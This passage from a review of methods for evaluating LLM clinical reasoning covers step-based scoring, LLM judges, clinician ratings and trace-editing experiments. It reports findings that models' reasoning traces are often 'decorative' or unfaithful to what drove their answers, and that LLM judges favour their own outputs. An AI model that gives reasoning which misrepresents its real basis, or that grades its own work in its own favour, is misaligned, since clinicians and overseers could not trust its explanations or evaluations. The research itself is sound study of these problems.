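*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) also draws its reference steps from case reports but scores a trace in three ways. Completeness is the share of reference steps the trace covers, much like reasoning recall. Efficiency is the share of the model's own steps that move the case forward instead of repeating earlier ones. Factuality is the share of those useful steps that agree with medical sources. A factuality score could penalise the mistake about the liver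 transplant, and an efficiency score would discourage padding.

According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, this benchmark has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases. Of all these cases, 656 involve rare diseases. All the reports appeared after July 2024, which makes it less likely that older models had seen them. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) cite the study as evidence that models often omit critical steps in complex tasks such as planning treatment.

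Merenda and colleagues also describe a case in which one omitted step leads to a worse treatment. A 22-year-old man's lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face, and he has had similar symptoms before. The physician infers from the repeated swelling after minor injury that he has hereditary angioedema, for which the best option listed is fresh frozen plasma. Llama-3.3-70B's trace includes the diagnosis of angioedema and the fact that plasma can help in the hereditary form, but not the inference that he has that form. Its final recommendation is epinephrine, which works less well for him. If an expert had written five steps and the trace lacked only this one, it would score 0.80, because the decisive step has the same weight as the others.

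### Clinical reasoning graphs

All these scores require reference reasoning for every case. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, instead compared traces with one another to test whether language models reuse patterns of reasoning for similar illnesses, as experienced doctors are thought to do.

The study tested five models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro) on 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model worked through every case with three different prompts, which produced 750 traces. GPT-5.4 then converted each trace into a graph. The nodes are mostly findings and possible diagnoses, and the edges are relations such as "supports" and "argues against". For Mrs Lind, "swollen calf" and "pulmonary embolism" would be two nodes with a "supports" edge between them. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against their traces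 and found 98.4% of the edges correct.

The similarity of two graphs is a weighted average of five scores. Three measure the overlap in findings, diagnoses, and descriptive terms such as "acute-onset". The other two compare the pattern of connections and the proportion of edges that distinguish between diagnoses.

| Graphs compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same trace, converted twice | 0.825 |
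| Two models on the same case, both correct | 0.488 |
| Two models on the same case, both wrong | 0.484 |
| One model on two similar cases | 0.475 |
| One model on two dissimilar cases | 0.472 |
| Graphs with randomly shuffled labels | 0.466 |

Graph similarity therefore did not correspond to clinical similarity or correctness. Patel takes this to mean that models reach good diagnoses without reasoning consistently, as an expert would, and that an auditor may learn little from a model's performance on one case about how it will perform on the next.

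The measure may be too crude to support that conclusion. In Patel's breakdown, the shape of the graphs accounts for about 89% of the total similarity, while shared findings and diagnoses account for about 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from pairs in which neither graph has any descriptive terms, which count as a perfect match. GPT-5.4 recorded findings in the exact words of the trace, so two patients with the same kidney problem share a finding only if their traces word it identically. Even two conversions of the same trace had a content overlap of only 0.43. Allowing for synonyms hardly helped.

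On content alone, similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones for every model and prompt, but the averages were only 0.0021 for similar cases and 0.0006 for dissimilar ones. The groups of similar cases are also rather broad. Patel sorted the cases by organ system and divided some groups further, but kept the five lung cases together, for example, even though two lung diseases can call for quite different reasoning. There are also no graphs from doctors who worked through the same cases, so it is unclear whether doctors would have been more consistent. Patel acknowledges this gap and the measure's limited reliability.

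### How well LLM judges match clinicians

Most of the scores above depend on an LLM judge. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared three leading models with physicians as judges on five tasks, using the same scoring rubrics for both. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale for the two tasks that score only the diagnosis, or within 10% of the maximum score for the other three.

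| Task | Physicians with one another | Best of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnosis in an emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Reasoning in consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

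The best judge looks almost as good as a physician, but finding the best judge for a task requires physicians' scores for comparison. The 19-point rubric comes closest to scoring a trace, since it gives points for evidence for and against each diagnosis. On that rubric, GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. Gemini gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians, and Claude gave 57%, so the choice of judge alone could move a model's score by 17 percentage points. The physicians' agreement with each other, 67%, also limits how well any judge can do.

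Buckley and colleagues narrowed the gap by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores to produce PrecepTron. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored responses from only two cases raised the model's agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt did not consistently help. A judge trained this way learns the preferences of the particular physicians who did the scoring, whether those preferences are good or bad.

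Other checks vary just as much. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a judge's scores for generated clinical notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best judge agreed with clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites raw agreement of 0.68 to 0.99 for medical answers, but high raw agreement can mislead. If 95 of 100 answers leave out nothing important, a judge that never reports an omission will be right 95% of the time.

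### Biases that remain

A judge model may also favour its own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, that model's bias is +2 positions.

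All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and removing the scoring rubric barely changed the average. Longer answers also ranked higher, with each doubling in length associated with a rise of 1.31 places after allowing for which model wrote the answer. Some of the longer answers may have been better, and physicians had not finished their review, so the study can't show which rankings were most accurate.

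Buckley and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic self-preference in three judges on four tasks. Their judges scored answers instead of ranking them, which may explain the difference. Ansari and colleagues found that the bias was inconsistent in scores out of five. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less.

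A judge model probably has less room to favour related models when it checks one expert step at a time. In MedThink-Bench, GPT-4o-mini judged traces from GPT-4o, which belongs to the same model family. Zhou and colleagues' published error rates imply that it credited GPT-4o with about 2% more steps than the experts did, compared with 8% more for the unrelated Med42-70B. This shows no sign of a large bias, but it covers only one pair of related models.

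Other faults are harder to prevent by design. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges sometimes misdescribe the text they are grading or invent flaws in it. A yes-or-no format also forces judges to give a verdict when they have no good basis for one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether judges can recognise such cases and abstain.

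A judge that matched physicians perfectly would still have the rubric's weaknesses. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case and had PrecepTron score its response. From 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words) of the case, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on all four cases scored with the 19-point rubric. PrecepTron's errors may explain part of this. But if a model can earn most of the points before it has read most of the findings, a high score is weak evidence that its reasoning depends on them.

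## Clinicians' ratings of reasoning traces

A clinician reading a trace can notice an error that no rubric anticipated, such as the false claim that Mrs Lind had taken a long flight. Many studies therefore ask clinicians to score traces. The scores depend on who the clinicians are, what scale they use and what they know about the case.

### How a rating study works

In most of these studies, one to five clinicians read a model's output alongside the record or exam question it responds to. They score qualities such as accuracy, completeness and usefulness, often on a scale of 1 to 5. In a blinded study, they don't know which model wrote each output, so a model's reputation can't influence their scores.

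Researchers also have to decide whether to show raters the right answer. For an exam question, the answer helps raters spot mistakes, and the clinicians who compared ClinMPO's traces with those of its starting model could see it. For a forecast, showing the outcome is riskier. A doctor who knows that Mrs Lind lived for 40 months may criticise a trace that predicted her death within two years, but might have approved of it before knowing the outcome.

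*Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing a reference answer changes ratings. Three senior surgeons wrote 15 difficult scenarios with reference answers. Five others rated responses from five models on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response was safe for the patient. They first rated the responses without the reference answers, then saw the answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes.

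About one rating in ten depended on whether the surgeon had seen a reference answer. Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had at first accepted flawed reasoning because it sounded right. That is plausible, but the reference answers were the opinions of three colleagues, and the surgeons may have marked down some acceptable alternatives for differing from them.

### Measuring agreement between raters

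If one doctor gives a trace 2 and another gives it 5, the average of 3.5 describes neither opinion. Studies therefore report how well raters agree, often with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

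Suppose two oncologists mark 100 traces as acceptable or unacceptable, and then do the same for a second set of 100.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that each oncologist accepts | 50 | 90 |
| Both accept | 41 | 81 |
| Both reject | 41 | 1 |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 82% of traces in both sets. In the second set, each rater accepts 90% of traces, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance, and kappa is zero. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters disagree, or just that nearly every trace gets the same score.

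Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly every answer. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave identical clinical scores to 98.2% of 110 chatbot answers for surgical patients, yet kappa was only 0.49. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is less affected by this problem.

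Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 and a 5. For numerical scores, many studies use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Researchers often report it for the average of all k raters, which is more reliable than one person's score. The value for a single rater is:

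ICC_single = ICC_average / (k − (k − 1) · ICC_average)

With four raters and an ICC of 0.36 for their average, a single rater's ICC is 0.36/2.92, or 0.12.

### ClinicRealm

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of the reasoning given with real outcome predictions. The models predicted either death during a hospital stay or readmission within 30 days of discharge, with deaths in those 30 days counted as readmissions. They used either a structured record, which lists measurements such as vital signs day by day, or the discharge summary a doctor wrote at the end of the stay.

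For each of the four combinations, the researchers randomly chose 25 patients and took the output of the language model that had predicted best. Five clinicians with expertise in internal and critical care medicine scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on three scales. They saw the patient's data, the full output and the true outcome. The table gives their mean scores, with Fleiss' kappa in brackets. It also gives the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranked patients by risk.

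| Task | AUROC | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, structured record | 0.860 | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) | 4.03 (0.57) |
| Readmission, structured record | 0.657 | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) | 4.05 (0.35) |
| Death, discharge summary | 0.979 | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) | 4.65 (0.43) |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 0.876 | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) | 3.13 (0.66) |

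The AUROCs for structured records come from GPT-4o for predicting death and GPT-5 for predicting readmission, but the clinicians may have read traces from a different model that performed about as well.

Kappa ranges from 0.26 to 0.79, which is respectable for judgements of this kind, but it is unclear how many ratings were used to calculate it. According to the paper, each clinician scored 20 cases, five from each task. That makes 25 ratings per task, or one per patient if all 100 patients were rated, but kappa needs several ratings of the same patient. The reported average of 3.41 is also impossible with 25 whole-number scores, because their average must be a multiple of 0.04. The clinicians probably scored more cases than the paper describes.

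### Ratings compared with predictions

Only one of the four tasks had both highly rated reasoning and accurate predictions. In that task, which used discharge summaries to predict deaths, the reasoning received the highest ratings on every scale and the predictions were nearly perfect. But doctors write these summaries after the patient has died or gone home. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "expired" but acknowledge that the remaining text still reveals the outcome. Recognising a death that has already happened takes little foresight, and readers have little reason to object to the model's explanation of it.

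On the other three tasks, better predictions tended to come with worse ratings. Readmission from discharge summaries had the second-best predictions but the worst ratings on all three scales, while readmission from structured records had the worst predictions and the second-best ratings. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, especially since different models wrote the traces, but these results don't support the idea that well-rated reasoning indicates accurate forecasting.

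AUROC depends only on ranking, so it also doesn't show how often the models wrongly predicted the outcome, which the clinicians would have seen. Of the 100 sampled patients, 84 did not have the outcome, and the models wrongly predicted it for 60 of them. The clinicians knew the outcomes, so more than half the time they were reading an argument for an outcome they knew had not occurred. This may have lowered the scores they gave.

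The clinicians also marked specific errors. They found false or unsupported facts, such as an illness the patient did not have, in 17 of the 60 false alarms and in none of the 39 correct predictions. This suggests that invented facts contribute to false alarms, although the clinicians may have searched harder when they knew a prediction was wrong. Zhu and colleagues write that missed cases are "characterized by flawed clinical reasoning", but their sample contained only one missed case.

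Adding up every type of error gives at most 27 affected cases, so in at least 33 of the 60 false alarms, no clinician found anything wrong with the reasoning, even knowing the true outcome. Some of these traces may contain errors that everyone missed. Others may resemble the trace for the Mrs Lind who lived 40 months, in which sound reasons led to a wrong forecast.

A study of lung cancer found an even wider gap between ratings and predictions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes in the chest, which affects whether surgeons operate straight away. Pathology reports after surgery showed that it had spread to them in 104 of 767 patients. The language models received each patient's data and a probability from a conventional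 statistical model, and had to explain their reasoning step by step and give their own probability.

One clinician rated 100 of the traces for logic, factual accuracy and invented content, and gave 91 of them 5 out of 5 and the other nine a 4. The best combination of models had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.752 for its conventional model alone. Given one patient whose cancer had spread and one whose cancer had not, it would give the higher risk to the wrong one about 22% of the time. Because the ratings were all 4 or 5, they can't help a doctor tell which predictions to doubt. The scale may also have been too easy to score highly on, or the clinician too generous, and with only one rater there is no way to check.

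### Faults behind a high average

Scoring each step of the reasoning separately gives more information than one overall score. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on nine difficult kidney cases. Each model received the case in three parts and completed nine steps, from summarising the patient to planning for sudden deterioration. Four kidney specialists, who did not know which model had written each response, scored each step as incorrect (0), reasonable but not ideal (1) or correct (2).

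Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average rating and Llama 4 Maverick the lowest. Across all the models, the weakest steps were listing possible diagnoses at the start (6.56) and planning treatment (6.58). The strongest were summarising the patient and updating the diagnosis after test results (both 7.50). The rating scale is unclear. The maximum would be 8 if the figures are sums of the four specialists' scores, but Gemini averaged 8.00 on two steps with a standard deviation of almost 0.9, which would require some scores above 8. The order of the steps is therefore more informative than the numbers.

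In one case, a patient being treated for a kidney disorder suddenly developed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, and the models did not adapt their treatment plans adequately. A specialist can quickly recognise that kind of failure, which would be easy to miss in an overall score. However, the intraclass correlation coefficient for the four specialists' average was only 0.36, so a different panel could have scored the steps quite differently.

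Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) combined scores with written comments in *Intelligence without intuition*. Five Austrian physiotherapy lecturers, who also treat patients, rated Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on five cases of low-back pain. The lecturers read summaries of their reasoning that the models wrote on request, because full traces were not available for every model. The median score was 8 or 9 out of 10 for every model on every quality rated, including reasoning, correctness and usefulness.

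The comments were much less favourable. The physiotherapists described the reasoning as a checklist whose steps did not connect, and complained that the models settled on a diagnosis too early and paid little attention to patients' fears and goals. Gemini switched from a slipped disc to pelvic joint pain without referring back to its earlier idea. The physiotherapists considered it contradictory that DeepSeek-R1 tried to reduce a patient's fear of movement while advising the patient to brace the abdomen. The most common difference they noted from their own reasoning was a lack of intuition, by which they meant a sense, learned from experience, of which findings matter most.

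Some of these complaints concern style, or information that nobody could get from a written case, such as how the patient moves. But the contradictions are faults in the reasoning, and the median scores don't show them.

Agreement was also very poor. The ICC for the five raters' average was 0.12 overall and 0.00 for reasoning, the quality with the most detailed instructions. One of the five never scored reasoning. Most scores were close to 8 or 9, and with so little variation, the ICC may exaggerate how much the raters disagreed. Even so, the scores can't reliably separate better traces from worse ones. Knauer and colleagues estimate that detecting a one-point difference between models would take about 23 raters.

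Agreement between assessors can also be high. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, two assessors graded how Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 reasoned about blistering diseases of the mouth. Their weighted kappa was 0.88, and they rated 61% of Claude's responses and 40% of Gemini's as good. They had only four diseases to consider and a short scale that included "good" and "poor", which leaves less room for disagreement than scoring a treatment plan for back pain from 0 to 10.

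### Wrong answers and long traces

For *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025), one clinician, also an author, reviewed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for 100 licensing-exam questions. The model answered 93 correctly, and Moëll and colleagues judged its reasoning in those cases to be sound. The review is most useful on the seven errors, where it shows which step went wrong. In one trace, the model correctly identified that a man's leg had lost its blood supply and that he needed urgent treatment. It then chose surgery, although the question was about the next step, which was to start the blood thinner heparin.

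Traces for wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for correct ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven errors. Moëll and colleagues suggest that doctors could use length as a warning sign and treat answers with fewer than 5,000 characters of reasoning as more reliable. But harder questions may again explain both the length and the mistakes.

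The warning would also raise many false alarms. Trace lengths for correct answers had a standard deviation of 2,132 characters. If those lengths are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the traces, or 24, exceed 5,000 characters. A doctor who double-checked every trace that long would therefore review about 24 right answers to catch at most seven wrong ones. That may be worthwhile when a mistake could lead to a patient losing a leg.

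### Doctors and lay readers

Patients also read medical explanations, usually without the knowledge to check them. In addition to their experiments with altered exam questions, Afolabi and colleagues compared doctors' ratings with those of lay people. They took 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer each one briefly. The answers were explanations for patients rather than step-by-step traces. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

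| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

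The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, while the lay readers trusted all three about equally. The lay readers did distinguish between the models in other ways. They noticed that ChatGPT gave clearer steps to take, but they found its answers the hardest to understand. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate also tended to be harder for lay readers to understand.

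Lay readers' trust followed medical accuracy for only one model. Across the 30 questions, the correlation was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, and most of the lay readers were young Europeans. Still, the results suggest that a patient's confidence in an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

The physicians' ratings were not very consistent either. The ICC was 0.49 for the average of the five physicians' ratings and 0.50 for the average of the ten lay people's, which corresponds to about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person. Averaging over a panel makes comparisons between models more reliable, but a doctor usually reads an explanation alone when treating a patient.

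### What a reader can't see

Occasionally a trace visibly contradicts the model's answer. One of DeepSeek-R1's seven errors concerned a three-week-old baby with green vomit. According to Moëll and colleagues, the trace reached the correct option, an abnormally developed pancreas, but the model then chose a different one. They argue that doctors should see the trace as well as the answer, because here the trace would have led them to the right diagnosis.

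This example is ambiguous, because elsewhere in the paper Moëll and colleagues describe the same trace as fixated on a blocked intestine, the diagnosis behind the wrong option. If that description is right, the trace and the answer were consistent. Readers can notice when a trace contradicts the answer, but when it supports the answer, they can't tell from reading it whether the model relied on it, as with the two identical traces for Mrs Lind.

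Yu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their ratings, that the traces seem "medically sound, rather than arbitrary explanations fitted to the final prediction". A clinician's ratings are reasonable evidence that the traces were medically sound. But an explanation fitted to a prediction can also be medically sound, especially if the model has the patient's scan results and tumour markers to draw on.

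The prompt in Yu and colleagues' experiment included the conventional model's probability, which was another possible source for the language model's prediction. A language model could adjust that figure slightly and then describe the patient's tumour in terms that any surgeon would accept. The clinician would have had no reason to rate such a trace below 5. To find out how much the prediction depended on the supplied figure, Yu and colleagues could have changed it from, say, 10% to 60% while keeping the patient's data the same, then checked whether the language model's own probability changed too and whether the trace gave the figure as the reason.

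## Editing the case or the trace to see what changes

Researchers can sometimes find out whether a model used its trace by editing either the trace or the case and running the model again. Reading the trace alone can't show this. The two kinds of edit test different things.

Suppose a model predicts that Mrs Lind will die within two years, and its trace cites her cancer's spread to her brain and bones and two failed courses of chemotherapy. Without changing her record, a researcher could rewrite the trace to describe one small tumour that is responding well to treatment, then have the model continue from the edited trace to a forecast. If the trace produces the forecast, the model should now predict survival. If it still predicts death, it is relying on the record or on something it worked out before it wrote the trace.

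The researcher could edit the record instead. If the trace lists the evidence the model used, deleting the metastases from the record should remove them from the new trace and make the forecast more hopeful. Shortening her drug list should not change the forecast, and the metastases should stay in the trace. If the forecast does change and the trace still doesn't mention drugs, the trace has left out something that affected the forecast.

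A forecast that stays the same after an edit is harder to interpret than one that changes. The model may not have used the edited text, or the remaining evidence may have been enough to produce the same forecast.

### Thirty edits to questions and traces

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* edits both the case and the trace. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical multiple-choice benchmarks. Nine are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of them medical. Two more, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, have 8 billion parameters and were trained to reason. The other three, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, are commercial.

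Seventeen of the 30 edits alter the trace by cutting it short, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting an irrelevant remark, swapping two steps, or rewording it. The model then continues from the altered text. The other 13 alter the question by dropping a sentence, changing the patient's age or sex, adding an irrelevant fact, negating a finding, reversing a word such as "mild", or changing a time. The model then answers the new question from scratch.

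One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B identified the condition and correctly chose acetazolamide. When Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic", the new trace began, "Mountain sickness, also known as acute mountain sickness (AMS), is a condition", and ended with the same drug. Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops over years at high altitude, so the trace is about the wrong disease. But doctors also use acetazolamide for the chronic form, so the drug may still be the best of the four options.

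Xu and colleagues sorted the results by whether the new trace mentions the edited detail and whether the answer changes. The table covers 10,615 edits to age, sex, negation and severity, for the 11 models whose traces they had.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

They call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate and use it as their main measure of unfaithful reasoning. It was between 68% and 96% for nine of the 11 models. It was 50.9% for the small DeepSeek-R1 and 25.6% for Meditron-7B, though Meditron-7B's derailed traces make its rate hard to interpret. In both models, the answer often changed without the trace mentioning the edit.

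### What an unchanged answer can show

Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions to see whether the right answer had changed. In 98.5% of them, neither thought it clearly had. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the original answer as still defensible after nearly every edit, so a perfect reasoner would usually have kept it too. The models' unchanged answers are thus almost no evidence of a fault, and any criticism of the models has to be based on what their traces leave out.

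The 98.5% is also less reliable than it looks. It includes questions that a clinician called ambiguous, and the two agreed in only 60.4% of cases that the answer had not changed. About a quarter of the sample had only an irrelevant fact added, which should not change the answer.

Some of the edited questions made little medical sense. One clinician judged 26.9% of the edited questions invalid, and the other judged 5.6% invalid. The age rule changes any patient over 60 to age 8, 14 or 17, regardless of the other details in the question. The sex rule swaps "man" and "woman" but doesn't change pronouns, so an edited question could use both "woman" and "he" for the same patient. A model that treats such a detail as a mistake and answers the rest of the question is behaving reasonably.

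A good trace also doesn't have to mention every fact. The published figures on how often each edit applied imply that about 60% of the 10,615 edits changed only age or sex, which often doesn't affect the answer. A model can also take a fact into account without restating it. If a question no longer reports a fever, the new trace may leave fever out, and software that searches for a phrase such as "does not" would miss this.

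Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. One of them labelled 150 traces by hand, and on the 122 clear cases the software found 97% of the traces that used the edit. Most of its errors were false positives, such as counting an unrelated "no longer" as a response to a negated symptom. They also had Qwen2.5-14B judge whether each trace used the edit in its reasoning, and the overall rate changed only from 72.9% to 74.3%. The figure is therefore a fair count of traces that show no sign of the edit, but it doesn't measure how many of them should have shown one.

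A bigger problem is that the rate doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the trace. In the mountain-sickness example, Llama may have misread "chronic" as "acute", reasoned about the acute disease, and taken its answer from that reasoning. The answer would then depend on the trace, but the example would still count as decoupled. The example does show that the model missed a word in the question, which a doctor would also want to know.

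Dropping one sentence from the question changed between 33% and 72% of the nine open models' answers, so the answers depended at least partly on what the question said. The decoupling rate excludes this edit because dropping a sentence adds no new word for the software to find in the trace.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide smaller effects, because the answer changes only if another option overtakes the original one. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) measured the margin by which a model preferred one diagnosis over its rivals, before and after removing evidence. In one case, removing history related to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, cut the margin by 6.13 points on the model's scoring scale, but the diagnosis stayed first, so counting only changed answers would have missed the effect. In another, the margin fell by 9.50 points and the diagnosis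 dropped to second.

### Damaged traces

Editing the trace tests more directly whether the model uses it. Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five kinds of trace edit and found a median change of about zero across the 14 models. They also report how often individual edits changed the answer, which leads to a different conclusion. The table shows six of the open models.

| Model | Accuracy, trace intact | Accuracy, trace edited | Answers changed by cutting the trace short | Answers changed by rewording |
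|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 53% | 30% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 50% | 26% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 66% | 11% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 67% | 17% | 0% |
| Med42-8B | 66% | 66% | 23% | 10% |
| Meditron-7B | 24% | 21% | 53% | 67% |

Accuracy can stay level while many answers change, if the changes fix about as many mistakes as they create. Some answers change simply because the model is unstable. Mistral changed 23% of its answers when the trace was only reworded, so the 30% it changed when the trace was cut short is weak evidence that the missing steps mattered. Qwen2.5-14B changed none of its answers after rewording but 17% after a cut, which suggests that the missing text had some influence.

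The edits were also mild. The main text describes one edit as replacing a "decisive token", but the appendix shows that it shifts an arbitrary number in the trace by one to seven. The inserted remarks seem to come from tests on mathematics, and one is a reminder about the order of operations. None of the edits changes the trace to support a different option. The model still has the question and can write more steps before it answers, so a model that depended on its reasoning could often recover from the edits.

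Compared with direct answering, chain-of-thought prompting changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points across the nine open models, so these models generally did not need a trace to do as well as they did. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1. Xu and colleagues take these results as further evidence that the trace is decorative. However, unless the two large losses came from the format or from how the answers were read, writing the trace changed which answers those two models chose.

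Training models to reason did not clearly change the result. Editing the traces of HuatuoGPT-o1 and the small DeepSeek-R1 changed their accuracy by about one point or less. Each model kept its original answer on 93% of questions after at least one of the cuts. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had settled on their answers early. However, a question counts toward the 93% even if the model kept its answer only when three-quarters of the trace was left intact, and the model could rewrite the missing quarter.

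Xu and colleagues stored only the answers after each edit for the three commercial models, so these models have no decoupling rate. Editing the trace changed their accuracy by at most 0.6 points. In a separate check, reordering the options cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77.3% to 38.5%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's reliance on the position of the options. Such a large fall is surprising for a capable model, and an error in matching the new letters to the options could also cause it. None of the 14 models is near the strongest available in late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

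Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and "unfaithful" if it also misdescribes what did. Suppose a model uses Mrs Lind's metastases to settle on a prediction of death, and then writes a trace that cites them. The trace is decorative, but her oncologist can still learn the real reason from it. If the model had used her drug list instead and written the same trace, the trace would also be unfaithful. The experiments provide evidence about whether the trace drives the answer, but Xu and colleagues say this evidence doesn't establish that the trace misleads.

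### Edits that imply a different answer

A stronger test changes the trace so that it supports another answer. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical models that answer questions about images. Each model answered 1,000 questions about X-rays and other scans. The main results cover about 500 questions per model that have a fixed set of possible answers, mostly yes or no.

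The model first writes its reasoning, such as a statement that the heart looks enlarged. GPT-4o-mini then changes one clinical detail so that the text implies a different answer, while the image stays the same. If the model now gives that answer, it has followed the edited text.

A model may follow the edited text because it uses its own reasoning or because it defers to whatever a user supplies. Bhowal and colleagues therefore presented the same edited text in several ways. In one, the text takes the place of the model's own reasoning, and the model can write only the answer. In the others, the text appears in the prompt with a label. The table gives the share of answers that changed to the one the text implies.

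| How the edited text is presented | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As the model's own preceding reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As "evidence", with an instruction to rely on it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As "evidence", without the instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

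Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content of the edit. LLaVA-Med followed the text far more often when it was presented as the model's own reasoning than as outside evidence, the opposite of what deference would produce. Deference explains more of MedGemma's behaviour. Removing the instruction to rely on the evidence lowered the rate at which MedGemma followed the text by nine percentage points, and it followed text attributed to a senior radiologist slightly more often than text attributed to a student.

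These results are evidence against the idea that medical traces generally have no effect on the answer. They also suggest that Xu and colleagues found near-zero effects partly because their edits were mild and the model could continue reasoning afterward. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much these factors contributed.

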